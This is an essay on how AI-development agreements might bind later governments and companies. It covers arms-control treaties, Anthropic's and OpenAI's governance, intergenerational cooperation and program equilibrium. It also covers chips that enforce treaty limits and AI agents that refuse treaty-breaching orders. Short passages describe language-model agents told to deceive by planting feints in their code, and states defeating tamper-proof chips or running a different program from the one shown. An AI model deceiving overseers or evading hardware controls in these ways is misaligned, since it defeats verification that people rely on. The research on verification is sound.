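The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, and withdrew in August 2019 after giving six months' notice. Sixteen days later, it tested a missile that the treaty would have forbidden. Destroying the old missiles had not removed the engineers and factories that could make new ones.

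The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was a political commitment, and President Obama never sent it to the Senate. President Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018. International inspectors reported that Iran kept to its main limits for about another year, then began to exceed them one by one. How long each restriction lasted depended partly on how hard it was to undo. Iran had filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete, which it could not easily reverse, but it had only stored its spare centrifuges and could bring them back quickly.

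The Iran nuclear deal let a participant bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Iran's supporters could not block their return with a veto. This provision still worked seven years after the United States left the deal. Britain, France and Germany used it to restore the sanctions in September 2025, though Russia and China refused to recognise the result.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the parties used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, including inspections and data exchanges, but said it would respect the limits.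 The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American assessment that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during 2024. So Russia roughly kept to the limits for a while without inspections, but American officials could no longer be sure of its compliance.

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States had not replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Six days later, Russia said it would respect the limits as long as the United States did (Wolf 2026). That leaves the two largest nuclear arsenals under an informal, conditional promise, with no inspections to verify compliance. *Nukes Without Limits*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites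 reports that the two governments agreed to keep talking, but says both seem poised to deploy more weapons.

Bush had to announce an exit, give a reason and wait six months while critics objected, but Trump only had to leave an offer unanswered. This difference matters for anyone drafting a new agreement, because a reluctant successor has to act to end a treaty that continues until somebody leaves, but can simply let a treaty that needs renewal expire.

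### Ulysses and his crew

In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without following their song to his death, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. The philosopher Jon Elster used Ulysses as a model of a person restraining his later self, and at first treated constitutions as a society's way of doing the same.

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster largely took back the comparison. The drafters of a constitution often restrain their opponents, or later majorities, and leave themselves as free as they can. Elster repeats a remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip that people in politics only try to bind others. A society also has no equivalent of Ulysses' crew, because the judges and soldiers who would hold it to its constitution are part of it and may change their minds along with everyone else.

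Elster's doubt applies to AI treaties with some force. If an American government signed a ten-year limit on AI development, its opponents could reasonably suspect that the limit was aimed at them, which would give them a reason to withdraw from it. But a treaty partner is outside American society and can help hold later governments to the limit. It is an unreliable enforcer, since it has its own interests and may want a different outcome.

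Governments can still make reversal harder, and the available devices differ in how a successor would get round them.

| Device | What a successor must do to reverse the policy | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional entrenchment | Win a large majority, sometimes more than once | Technical limits need frequent changes |
| Independent body | Replace its members or rewrite its mandate | Most of the experts work for the companies |
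| Long notice period | Announce the exit and wait | Secret work can begin during the wait |
| Assets in others' hands | Write them off | Governments may find no holder they both trust |
| Groups that gain from the rule | Defeat them politically | Those who gain from release are richer |
| Physical steps | Rebuild | An owner can hide copies of a model |

Entrenching a commitment in a constitution protects it less than it appears to once the public stops supporting it. The United States added a ban on alcohol to its constitution in 1919 and removed it fourteen years later. New Zealand banned nuclear weapons from its territory in 1987 with an ordinary law. Any later parliament could have repealed that law with a simple majority, but none has, because the ban is popular.

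Delegation has a better record in monetary policy. Elected governments are tempted to allow a little more inflation than they promised, so many leave interest rates to an independent central bank. *A Graphical Exposition of the Inconsistency of Optimal Monetary Plans* (Steindl, 2006) shows that a government can get nearly the same result as a fixed rule by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. An AI regulator who valued release at 2 when the government valued it at 5 could similarly keep a promise that the government would break. But central bankers can use prices that anybody can check, while an AI regulator would have to rely heavily on evidence from the developers.

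A notice period works best if it is as long as the other side needs to recover. In the example at the start of this section, the successor gains because the rival takes three years to return. If releasing the model required three years' notice, the rival could start rebuilding at once and return by the time the model was released. Whoever was in office would again be choosing between 10 and 4. Six months' notice, as in the ABM and INF treaties, would leave the rival exposed for two and a half years.

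A policy may last longest when the groups that gain from it defend it. Franklin Roosevelt funded American pensions from workers' own contributions so that workers would feel entitled to their pensions, and no later president has abolished the scheme. An AI agreement could create a similar group of evaluators, auditors and insurers whose living depended on it. They would defend inspections, but they would be less likely to defend a halt to AI development because it would leave them with little to inspect.

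A government can dismantle a data centre in front of foreign inspectors, and its successor would need a year or more to replace it. Deleting a model would help more, but no inspector can confirm that the government has deleted every copy.

### Who will control Anthropic?

A company can change its leaders faster than most countries can, and its new shareholders did not make its earlier promises. When Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, it described two special shares that are supposed to protect its mission from such changes. Neither share carries any right to profits. Lichtenberg (2026) sets out the terms in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

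| | Class F share | Class T share |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | A company owned by the seven co-founders | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats |
| Power | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the remaining directors | Elects a majority of the board |
| When it ends | When fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days | No end date, though the terms can be amended |

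Anthropic says the trustees "hold no equity in Anthropic" and do not share in its profits. They choose their own successors. They have no say over daily management, so their influence comes almost entirely from choosing directors.

The trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders' share elects three, but the trust's majority is not fully secure. 凤凰网 reports that a special rule applies to one of the trust's four seats. If the trust picks a new director for that seat, or removes the current one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of employees. The trust therefore fully controls three seats, the founders control three, and the staff may decide the seventh. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president, sits on the committee that can call the vote. Mowshowitz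 (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

The founders gained this power only recently. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that they had never had extra votes before. The founders have constrained their investors much more tightly than themselves, which fits Elster's account. Their successors will have less freedom, because once the founders' share lapses, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so no shareholder could replace the whole board at once, and the trust will no longer have to contend with the founders.

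It is harder to say how somebody could end the trust. In 2023, Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Three weeks before the filing, loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the company's certificate of incorporation let nobody convert the trust's share without the trust's consent, and inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. According to the filing, the arrangements for the loss of either share "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the trust's share passed to somebody with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

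Those provisions leave the company a lot of discretion. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), experts say the company has wide leeway in deciding whether it is benefiting society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes expensive. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, so people harmed by an unsafe model could not bring that claim.

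Both shares also determine who makes decisions at Anthropic, but not what those people decide. The trust already existed in February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals didn't. According to Mowshowitz, the filing makes clear that Anthropic won't slow down alone and that its business plan depends on AI that helps to improve itself.

Financial commitments may constrain a future chief executive of Anthropic more than the company's mission does. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, and that several of its suppliers were among the buyers. If a successor wanted to slow down, the company would still owe its suppliers and need revenue to pay them.

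### What became of OpenAI's promises?

OpenAI made a more striking promise in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A developer that kept this promise would drop out of the race at the most dangerous moment. But the charter left the details to be settled case by case, and only OpenAI could decide whether a rival was careful enough or close enough to qualify. OpenAI has kept competing with Anthropic, and no outsider can show that this breaks the promise.

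OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to hold the company to its mission. When OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, it capped their profits and left the board in control. In November 2023 the board used that control to dismiss Altman. Four days later, after an employee revolt and pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board still had the same legal powers, but nearly all the staff had threatened to move to Microsoft, which would have left it in control of very little. Anthropic's trustees could face the same threat if they appointed directors who ordered an expensive pause.

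In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which its nonprofit would give up control of the business. It dropped that provision the following May after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 removed the cap on profits and turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

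Nonprofit control survived, at least on paper, because public officials had the power to block its removal. Nobody had that power over the cap on profits when investors wanted it removed. A company's promise to a foreign rival would be equally unprotected unless the company also made it to someone with authority at home.

### Can an easier exit make an agreement last?

Binding a successor too tightly can be a mistake, because the successor will know things that the signatories didn't. Suppose the restricted model in the earlier example has a 10% chance of proving both safe and extremely useful, which would make its release worth 30 instead of 4. An absolute ban is worth 10 to the first country in either case. Suppose instead that a successor may release the model by paying the rival 6. It will do so only if the release is worth 30, because a gain of 4 wouldn't cover the payment. If the rival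 accepts these terms and closes its project, the arrangement is worth 12.4 to the first country on average. With no restraint at all, the rival keeps its project and the average is 6.6.

A rule can bind without being rigid. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action in all circumstances from rules that set out in advance how to respond to different circumstances. Using the second kind for AI is difficult because the parties must agree on when circumstances have changed, and a government eager to release its model will easily be convinced that they have.

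The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that governments use limited terms and renegotiation to deal with uncertainty about who will gain from an agreement. Her best-known case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1960s, countries such as West Germany and Italy feared that a permanent ban on acquiring nuclear weapons would leave them at a disadvantage in civilian nuclear technology, and some of them might not have signed a permanent treaty. The negotiators settled on a term of 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to continue. By 1995 the members knew much better how the treaty worked, and they extended it indefinitely.

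Exit clauses can serve a similar purpose. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* (2011) describes them as tools for managing risk, and Opinio Juris' *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (2005) endorses Helfer's view that withdrawals can sometimes help the international legal system function. A government that knows it can leave may sign a more demanding treaty. Schmidt's *Treaty Withdrawal and the Development of International Law* argues that withdrawal also pushes the remaining members to adopt reforms, which can improve the treaty for them.

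Flexibility helps only if it doesn't create a last round that both sides can see coming, in which they cheat because they have no future cooperation to lose. New START had a fixed end and no agreed successor. The Montreal Protocol has no end date, and its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, without each parliament having to ratify a new treaty. An AI agreement could use the same method to lower its compute threshold every year as training becomes more efficient. It could also continue by default after each review, and require any member that wants to withdraw to give as much notice as the slowest member would need to restart its own programme.

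## Why would a later generation carry on an agreement it never made?

Notice periods and independent regulators can slow a reluctant successor down, but eventually people who signed nothing must decide whether to keep their grandparents' burdensome promise. They must also decide how to treat later generations, over whom they have unusual power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes this imbalance as permanent. A weak country may one day become strong, but people born in 2200 will never be able to help or harm anybody alive in 2026. At most they can affect things that the dead cared about, for example by finishing or abandoning a project.

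### The pure intergenerational problem

*A Perfect Moral Storm* (Gardiner, 2006) uses climate change to show how serious this problem is. In its "pure intergenerational problem", generations never overlap, and each chooses whether to limit its pollution. Almost every generation would prefer that all generations limit their pollution than that none do. But each generation does better by polluting freely, whatever the others do.

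Suppose restraint costs a generation 2 and is worth 3 to the next one.

| What happens | First generation | Any later generation |
|---|---|---|
| Every generation shows restraint | −2 | 1 |
| No generation shows restraint | 0 | 0 |
| Every generation but this one shows restraint | 0 | 3 |

This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, but it is harder to solve. The first generation has no predecessor to benefit from, so it loses by cooperating even if every other generation cooperates too. If it refuses to start, the next generation is in the same position. Retaliation doesn't help, because the second generation can't punish the first for polluting. If it pollutes in return, it harms only later generations, which have done nothing wrong.

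Gardiner adds that a treaty between governments may hide the problem. We usually assume that a government represents its future citizens as well as its present ones. If governments represent only their present citizens, they can negotiate a weak agreement, keep it and call it a triumph. The United States and China could likewise verify and obey a limit on AI that they had set to suit people alive today.

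### How overlapping generations can repair the chain

Real generations do overlap, and this gives people a selfish reason to keep a rule they inherited. Suppose each member of a group pays a cost c when young to uphold a rule and receives a benefit b when old, provided the young of that time uphold it too. The young help only those old people who did their own share. Paying is worthwhile if

δb ≥ c

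With c = 1, b = 3 and δ = 0.5, the future benefit is worth 1.5 today, which exceeds c, so a young member helps. Each generation helps the one before it and relies on the one after it, so nobody returns help to the person who gave it.

The chain is fairly fragile. A young member who is unsure whether the next generation will carry on the agreement will do so only if the chance is at least two thirds. If the benefit takes two periods to arrive instead of one, it is worth only 0.75 today, and the member refuses. If it arrives after the member's death, a selfish member gives it no weight, however large.

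Economists have worked out when such chains can hold. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, showed that an organisation that outlives its members can induce them to cooperate more than they otherwise would. It may do best to give the youngest the hardest tasks, because they have the most to gain later. David Salant proved a folk theorem for overlapping players in 1991. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, found that a group can come close to any mutually beneficial outcome if its members live and overlap for long enough.

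Members in these models reach their last rounds at different times, so cooperation doesn't unravel as it does between two companies with a fixed end date. Older members may still stop contributing. Dickson and Shepsle, in *Working and Shirking*, describe stable arrangements in which members work until a set age and then shirk for the rest of their lives.

The young also need to know what happened before they arrived. If they see only whether an old member helped others, not why, someone who rightly refused to help a shirker looks like a shirker too. People then help everybody to keep a clean record, and shirking goes unpunished. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, found that even mild gaps in what people know about the past can rule out simple arrangements of this kind, and that more complicated ones are fragile. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk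 Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, similarly found that cooperation fails in some games if newcomers see only recent history. An AI agreement that has to outlast its founders therefore needs a permanent record of who broke it, who retaliated and why.

Experiments give the theory limited support. Xu and Potters (2018) compared two-person organisations that replaced one member at a time with organisations that replaced both at once. When membership overlapped, newcomers paid attention to the organisation's history, but they cooperated little more than newcomers who arrived together. *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that gave people a 50% chance of inheriting the resource they had just used. This made them more careful with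 it, except when the experimenters also played them the sound of people chatting. Staggering the terms of inspectors and officials seems worth doing, but it probably won't sustain an agreement by itself.

### Pensions, corn and harms that skip a generation

In *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation*, the philosopher Joseph Heath (2025) thinks that indirect reciprocity of this kind can support duties across time. His main example is retirement. A retired person's savings are only a claim on goods that younger people must produce. The young could refuse to honour that claim, for instance by letting inflation destroy its value, but they generally honour it and expect the same treatment from people younger still. People in rich countries can therefore give up about a fifth of their earnings and live for some 18 years without working.

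The arrangement depends on the relative size of the generations. In the earlier example, b is 3 if three workers each pay 1 towards every pensioner. With only one and a half workers per pensioner, b falls to 1.5, which is worth 0.75 to a young worker, less than the 1 they pay. *Intergenerational Cooperation and Justice between Age Groups* (Bognár, 2024) examines how such cooperation can break down as demographics change.

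Heath's earlier paper, *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice* (1997), makes the bolder claim that self-interest alone can stop people from using up what later generations will need. Arrhenius (1999), in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*, explains the argument with a simplified example. Four people of different ages share a corn field, and every twenty years the oldest dies and a new person joins. In each period, someone who works gets 2 for each person working, and someone who shirks gets 3 more than that, so each gets 3 if nobody works. By custom the oldest person may shirk, but if anyone younger does, everybody stops working for good. Following the custom earns a person 27 over a lifetime, while shirking from the start earns 16.

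Suppose people in 2000 can use a fertiliser that raises their own harvest by half but ruins the soil for ever from 2080, when they will all be dead. People working in the 2060s would know that they could not be rewarded from later harvests, so they would shirk. The generation before would foresee this and shirk as well, and so on back to 2000. The people who used the fertiliser would lose the cooperation they depended on. Heath concludes that every generation can threaten all earlier ones. He gives the Canada Pension Plan as a real example, which some baby boomers wanted to leave because they expected younger workers to reject the huge bill being passed on to them.

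Because the argument relies on self-interest, it also avoids a puzzle that the philosopher Derek Parfit raised. Large policies affect who meets whom, and so which children are born. People who grow up under a bad policy would often not have existed under a better one, so it is hard to say that the policy made them worse off.

But Arrhenius shows that Heath's threat applies to only some harms. If the soil is barren for twenty years and then recovers, a young person in the 2060s still earns 22 by following the custom and at most 14 by shirking. Cooperation survives, nobody punishes the people who used the fertiliser, and those alive in the 2080s go without a harvest. The same happens if the damage is permanent but leaves later people slightly better off working together than alone. If the fertiliser also kills the fish and game that people could live on without farming, later generations need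 the field even more and have even less reason to stop cooperating.

*Zipper arguments and duties regarding future generations* finds related weaknesses in moral versions of the chain, in which each generation has a duty to the next and so, indirectly, to everyone who comes later. A generation can pass on only what it has received, so how much it owes depends partly on its predecessors. A single generation can also break the chain by failing in its duty.

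Many researchers expect the danger from AI, unlike slow climate damage, to arrive within the lifetimes of people now alive, who therefore have a selfish reason to prevent it. But that reason may be too weak. Suppose a slowdown would deprive the living of benefits worth 10, spare them 6 in expected harm, and spare later people 100. The living would reject it on selfish grounds, although it would do more than ten times as much good as harm.

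### Do the living have any right to bind the unborn?

In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has the right to bind another. That question is separate from whether the later generation would gain by keeping an inherited rule. Jefferson thought it self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living" (usufruct is the right to use property without damaging it). He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution, law and public debt should lapse after that time. He didn't think the power to repeal a law was an adequate substitute, because factions and bribery can block repeal.

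Madison replied the following February that laws with an expiry date would cause violent struggles whenever they came up for renewal and would make property insecure. He pointed out that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that people who accept the improvements owe something in return. Some debts, such as money borrowed to repel an invader, benefit later generations as much as the one that borrows. Madison also thought that people tacitly accept a law if they could repeal it and don't. Without tacit consent, even majority rule would have no authority over someone who had just come of age.

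Edmund Burke, the British politician, went further that year in *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, describing society as a partnership that includes "those who are dead, and those who are to be born". Part of his argument is close to Heath's. He warned that a generation that tears up its inheritance teaches its successors to show as little respect for whatever it builds instead.

None of them specifies how much one generation must do for the next. To work this out, the American philosopher John Rawls asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) what rules people would choose if they didn't know their place in society, including which generation they belonged to. They would want a just savings principle, under which each generation sets aside what it could reasonably wish earlier ones had set aside. Once just institutions are secure, a generation need only maintain them. The principle covers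 Gardiner's first generation, because anyone choosing the rules might turn out to belong to it.

Rawls at first assumed that the people choosing principles of justice would care about their descendants. Later, he instead required them to pick a savings principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Some philosophers still see a gap, because Rawls bases justice on reciprocity and people who never coexist can't reciprocate. *The Savings Problem in the Original Position* (2016) tries to close it by adding the "sustainability of values" to the basic goods that Rawls thinks everyone wants. Even if this works, it gives people a reason to save but no way to enforce saving, and real people, unlike those in Rawls's thought experiment, know which generation they belong to.

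### Leaving a duty and leaving a danger

Jefferson's principle counts more strongly against taking large risks with AI than against a long treaty on AI, though it seems to count against the treaty as well. Later generations can reconsider and drop a duty to limit AI development, but they cannot vote away the danger from an AI system that nobody can control. The principle also gives each generation only usufruct, the right to use what it inherits without destroying it.

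A later generation can also lose its choice more gradually. Gardiner imagines a generation whose delay pushes its descendants past a climate threshold, so that they must burn still more fuel to survive, which harms the people after them. Something similar could happen if one generation handed over its power grids and hospitals to AI systems so completely that no people knew how to run them. If a later generation then found the systems unsafe, it would have to keep using them or let many people die.

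Restraint can do permanent harm too. If a ten-year limit on AI delays a cure, lifting the limit later won't help the people who died in the meantime. This is a good reason to review a limit regularly and to exempt medical work where possible. But a later generation can loosen an overly strict limit for everyone still to come, while it may be unable to undo a catastrophe.

### An experiment in cooperating with the future

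*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that tested whether people would give up anything for strangers they could never meet. Few would if people were purely selfish. Each "generation" was a group of five people with a pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another.

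When people decided individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Yet of the 18 pools that had a second generation, only 4 were still full when that generation arrived. Two lasted to the third generation and none to the fourth. The researchers then had each group vote, and gave every member the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived until their games ended.

Arithmetic explains much of the difference. If fair-minded people take 10 and greedy ones take 20, one greedy person is enough to empty the pool. When 68% of people are fair-minded, a random group of five has about a 15% chance of having no greedy members, but an 81% chance of having a fair-minded majority. Voting also reassured people that others would not waste their sacrifice, and the share who chose 10 or less rose to 88%. At that level, the chance of a fair-minded majority is about 99%.

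Voting still worked fairly well when restraint cost more, and also when people didn't know exactly how much they could safely take, according to *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023). This is encouraging because cooperation collapsed under an uncertain threshold in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, where no vote was binding.

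A vote of this kind needs somebody to enforce it. Hauser and colleagues tested a vote that bound only three of the five members. If the other two took 20 each, the three could save the pool only by taking 3 each. In simulations based on people's actual choices, 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations under the partial vote, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone. A country can bind its citizens by majority vote, but a treaty is much closer to the partial vote, because states can stay out. The experiment is therefore better evidence for national laws than for international agreements. The players also gave up only small sums, and no rival group stood to gain from their restraint.

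Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, tested a remedy that needs no central authority. Members of three-person groups could pay to fine one another after seeing what each had contributed. Without fines, 5 of 17 sequences reached the second group, 2 reached the third and none reached the fourth. With fines, 10 of 18 reached the second, 5 the third and 3 the fourth. So people will sometimes punish a contemporary for cheating strangers who come later, but not reliably enough to protect those strangers for long.

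### Who can speak for people not yet born?

Another approach is to appoint someone to represent future people. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* describes an experiment by Kamijo and colleagues in which groups of three made more sustainable choices when one member played a person from the future. Ordinary elected representatives may have the opposite effect. Balmford and colleagues cite an experiment in which cooperation fell when elected representatives decided for their voters.

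Several countries have created such a post, and two of them later dismantled it. Israel's parliament set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 under a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from ministries and ask for time to comment on bills, which gave him some power to delay them. Many members of parliament came to think he had too much power. When his term ended in 2006, parliament did not replace him, and it later abolished the post.

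Hungary's parliament elected its first ombudsman for future generations in 2008, with powers to investigate environmental complaints and take part in court cases. A new constitution merged the office into that of a general ombudsman from 2012, leaving a deputy with less independence and fewer powers. Under the same constitution, everyone must preserve natural resources for future generations.

Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, under a 2015 law. Public bodies must publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations, but they may reject them. The Welsh office has outlasted the other two, perhaps because it can embarrass a government but not block its plans, which gives politicians little reason to abolish it. Three cases can't prove that weaker offices last longer, but the pattern is plausible.

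Courts are harder to abolish. In 2021, Germany's constitutional court ruled that a climate law left too much of the work of cutting emissions until after 2030 and so threatened the future freedom of young people. Parliament tightened the law within months, although in 2024 it loosened the rules that hold individual ministries to their targets. The court could act because the people who brought the case included young people who were already alive, an option not open to people due to be born in 2080.

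International bodies have so far mostly issued statements. Gentile and Sacconi (2026), in *Justice Across Generations*, point to the United Nations' 2024 Declaration on Future Generations and a European Commission strategy on fairness between generations adopted this year. The declaration is not binding, so nobody can sue a government for ignoring it.

An AI agreement could give a representative of future people the right to see inspectors' reports, publish objections and delay for, say, six months any decision to loosen a limit. If the members jointly appointed and funded the representative for long terms, no single parliament could let the post lapse as Israel's did. A powerful member could still withhold its share of the money.

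## Could hardware or AI systems enforce an agreement themselves?

A later government can ignore an inspector, block a judge's appointment or stop paying a representative of future people. Some researchers therefore want to build compliance into a machine, so that neither side has to trust the other's later choices. The idea comes from a branch of game theory in which people write programs that make the moves for them.

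### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a computer program, and each program can read the other's text before choosing a move. Suppose the two AI companies, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both submit a program that delays if the other program is identical to it and trains otherwise. The texts match, so both companies delay and get 3 each. Company A can't do better by submitting a different program.

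| What A submits instead | What happens | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| "Always train" | The texts differ, so B trains too | 1 |
| "Always delay" | The texts differ, so B trains | 0 |
| The same rule in different words | Neither program finds a match, so both train | 1 |
| A program that searches B's for a weakness | The texts differ, so B trains whatever A does | At most 1 |

Cheating fails because B's program responds before the move instead of after it, so cooperation is stable even in a single round, however impatient the companies are. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against the others' harshest punishment. This is the folk theorem's result without repeated play, and it has the same weakness, since there can also be equilibria in which both companies train or the arrangement is unfair.

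Demanding an exact copy is also fragile. If American and Chinese engineers wrote the same rule in different programming languages, the programs would not match and both companies would train. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposes a program called FairBot that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Under the theorem, a formal system that can prove that a statement is true if it is provable can also prove the statement itself. The system can prove from FairBot's code that two FairBots cooperate if their cooperation is provable. It can therefore prove that they cooperate, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

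*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) offers a simpler program that cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise does what its opponent would do against it. To find out, it can simulate the opponent, which may simulate it in turn, but the chain ends after about 20 steps on average. An opponent that always cheats averages 1.2 against this program, when it could have had 3. With a third player, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number can grow without limit, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) relaxes the demand for exact copies in another way, by letting sufficiently similar programs cooperate.

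All these programs depend on seeing the opponent's real program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that if both players can swap in a program that looks the same but behaves differently, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, so both companies would train. In their simulations with eight programs, cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. When programs needed 80% confidence before cooperating, every equilibrium was mutual defection if they could remove 47% of their uncertainty about which program they faced, but full cooperation became stable at 48%. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under complete transparency.

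AI models can already read such programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed language models 239 programs and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, and newer models would probably do better. The researchers told some AI agents to use deception when writing their own programs, and these agents put feints in their code but gained little from them. However, a government can show its rival one program and run another, so a treaty would need a physical mechanism to tie the published program to what happens in the data centre.

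### Chips that report or refuse

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building enforcement into the hardware. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second, openly designed processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. This processor could sign statements that a rival could check, for example that a training run stayed below a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number or the model. It could also block a forbidden computation, or encrypt a finished model so that it worked only on approved chips. If anyone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

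Governments could use these devices either to verify compliance only or to enforce rules as well. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares the two approaches.

| | Verification only | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden training run | Goes ahead, but the owner can't show that it complied | Doesn't start |
| A government that wants to leave | Stops cooperating, and rivals notice | Must defeat the devices or make new chips |
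| Worst failure | The agreement collapses into a sudden race | One state frees its own chips while its rivals' stay locked |

Hardware that enforces an agreement also restrains the victim of a breach, which can make cheating more attractive. With the payoffs used earlier for a permanent lead, cheating is worthwhile if it has more than about a 20% chance of producing such a lead. Suppose that chance is 15% if the honest side can resume training the same day, and 30% if it must first spend months unlocking its own chips. Cheating would then be worthwhile only under enforcement, provided the cheat could defeat the devices. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable, except against a breach that could do decisive damage within hours, before anyone could respond. They don't find such a breach particularly plausible at present.

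Tampering is the main technical problem, because the enclosure has to withstand a state that owns the chip and can spend years attacking it. Devices could also be sabotaged at the factory, so Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in every thousand finished devices in detail. That gives a 63% chance of catching at least one if 1,000 devices are sabotaged, but only a 0.1% chance if just one is, and one might be enough to steal a model. Rival blocs could each supply a processor and make the device lock if the processors' outputs differed, though both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors.

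Existing chips are another gap in hardware enforcement. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers retrofitted hardware and changes to firmware and software, but someone would still have to register and monitor any unconverted chips. The devices also can't detect how the results of a computation are used. For example, a search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the person running it means to repair or exploit them.

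The complete system was still a proposal in April 2025, and Petrie and colleagues expected that meeting a very high security standard could take several years. They hoped American export rules issued that January would create demand for secure chips, but the Trump administration abandoned those rules in May. Some components, including chips that encrypt data while processing it, are already on sale, but in 2026 they were still not secure against a determined state.

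### Agents that follow a treaty

The paper *Treaty-Following AI* proposes building the restraint into the AI systems that governments use. A treaty-following agent would carry out its government's instructions unless they would breach a designated treaty. Before acting, it would look up the relevant provisions, weigh possible interpretations and estimate the chance of a breach. If the treaty set the acceptable risk at 10% and the agent estimated a 30% chance that a planned training run would breach it, the agent would refuse and might suggest a smaller run.

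The proposal addresses the danger that a government could break treaties more easily if it replaced its officials with AI agents that were merely loyal. Officials who receive an illegal order may object, leak it or fear prosecution, but such agents would probably do none of these.

The governments would have to agree on the treaty's text and on which agents it covers, since a ministry could otherwise pass a forbidden task to another ministry's agents that aren't covered. They would also have to decide who is responsible when an agent breaks the treaty anyway, because current law may not treat an autonomous agent's act as the state's own. *Treaty-Following AI* recommends attributing the act to the state that deployed the agent, without making the agent a legal person.

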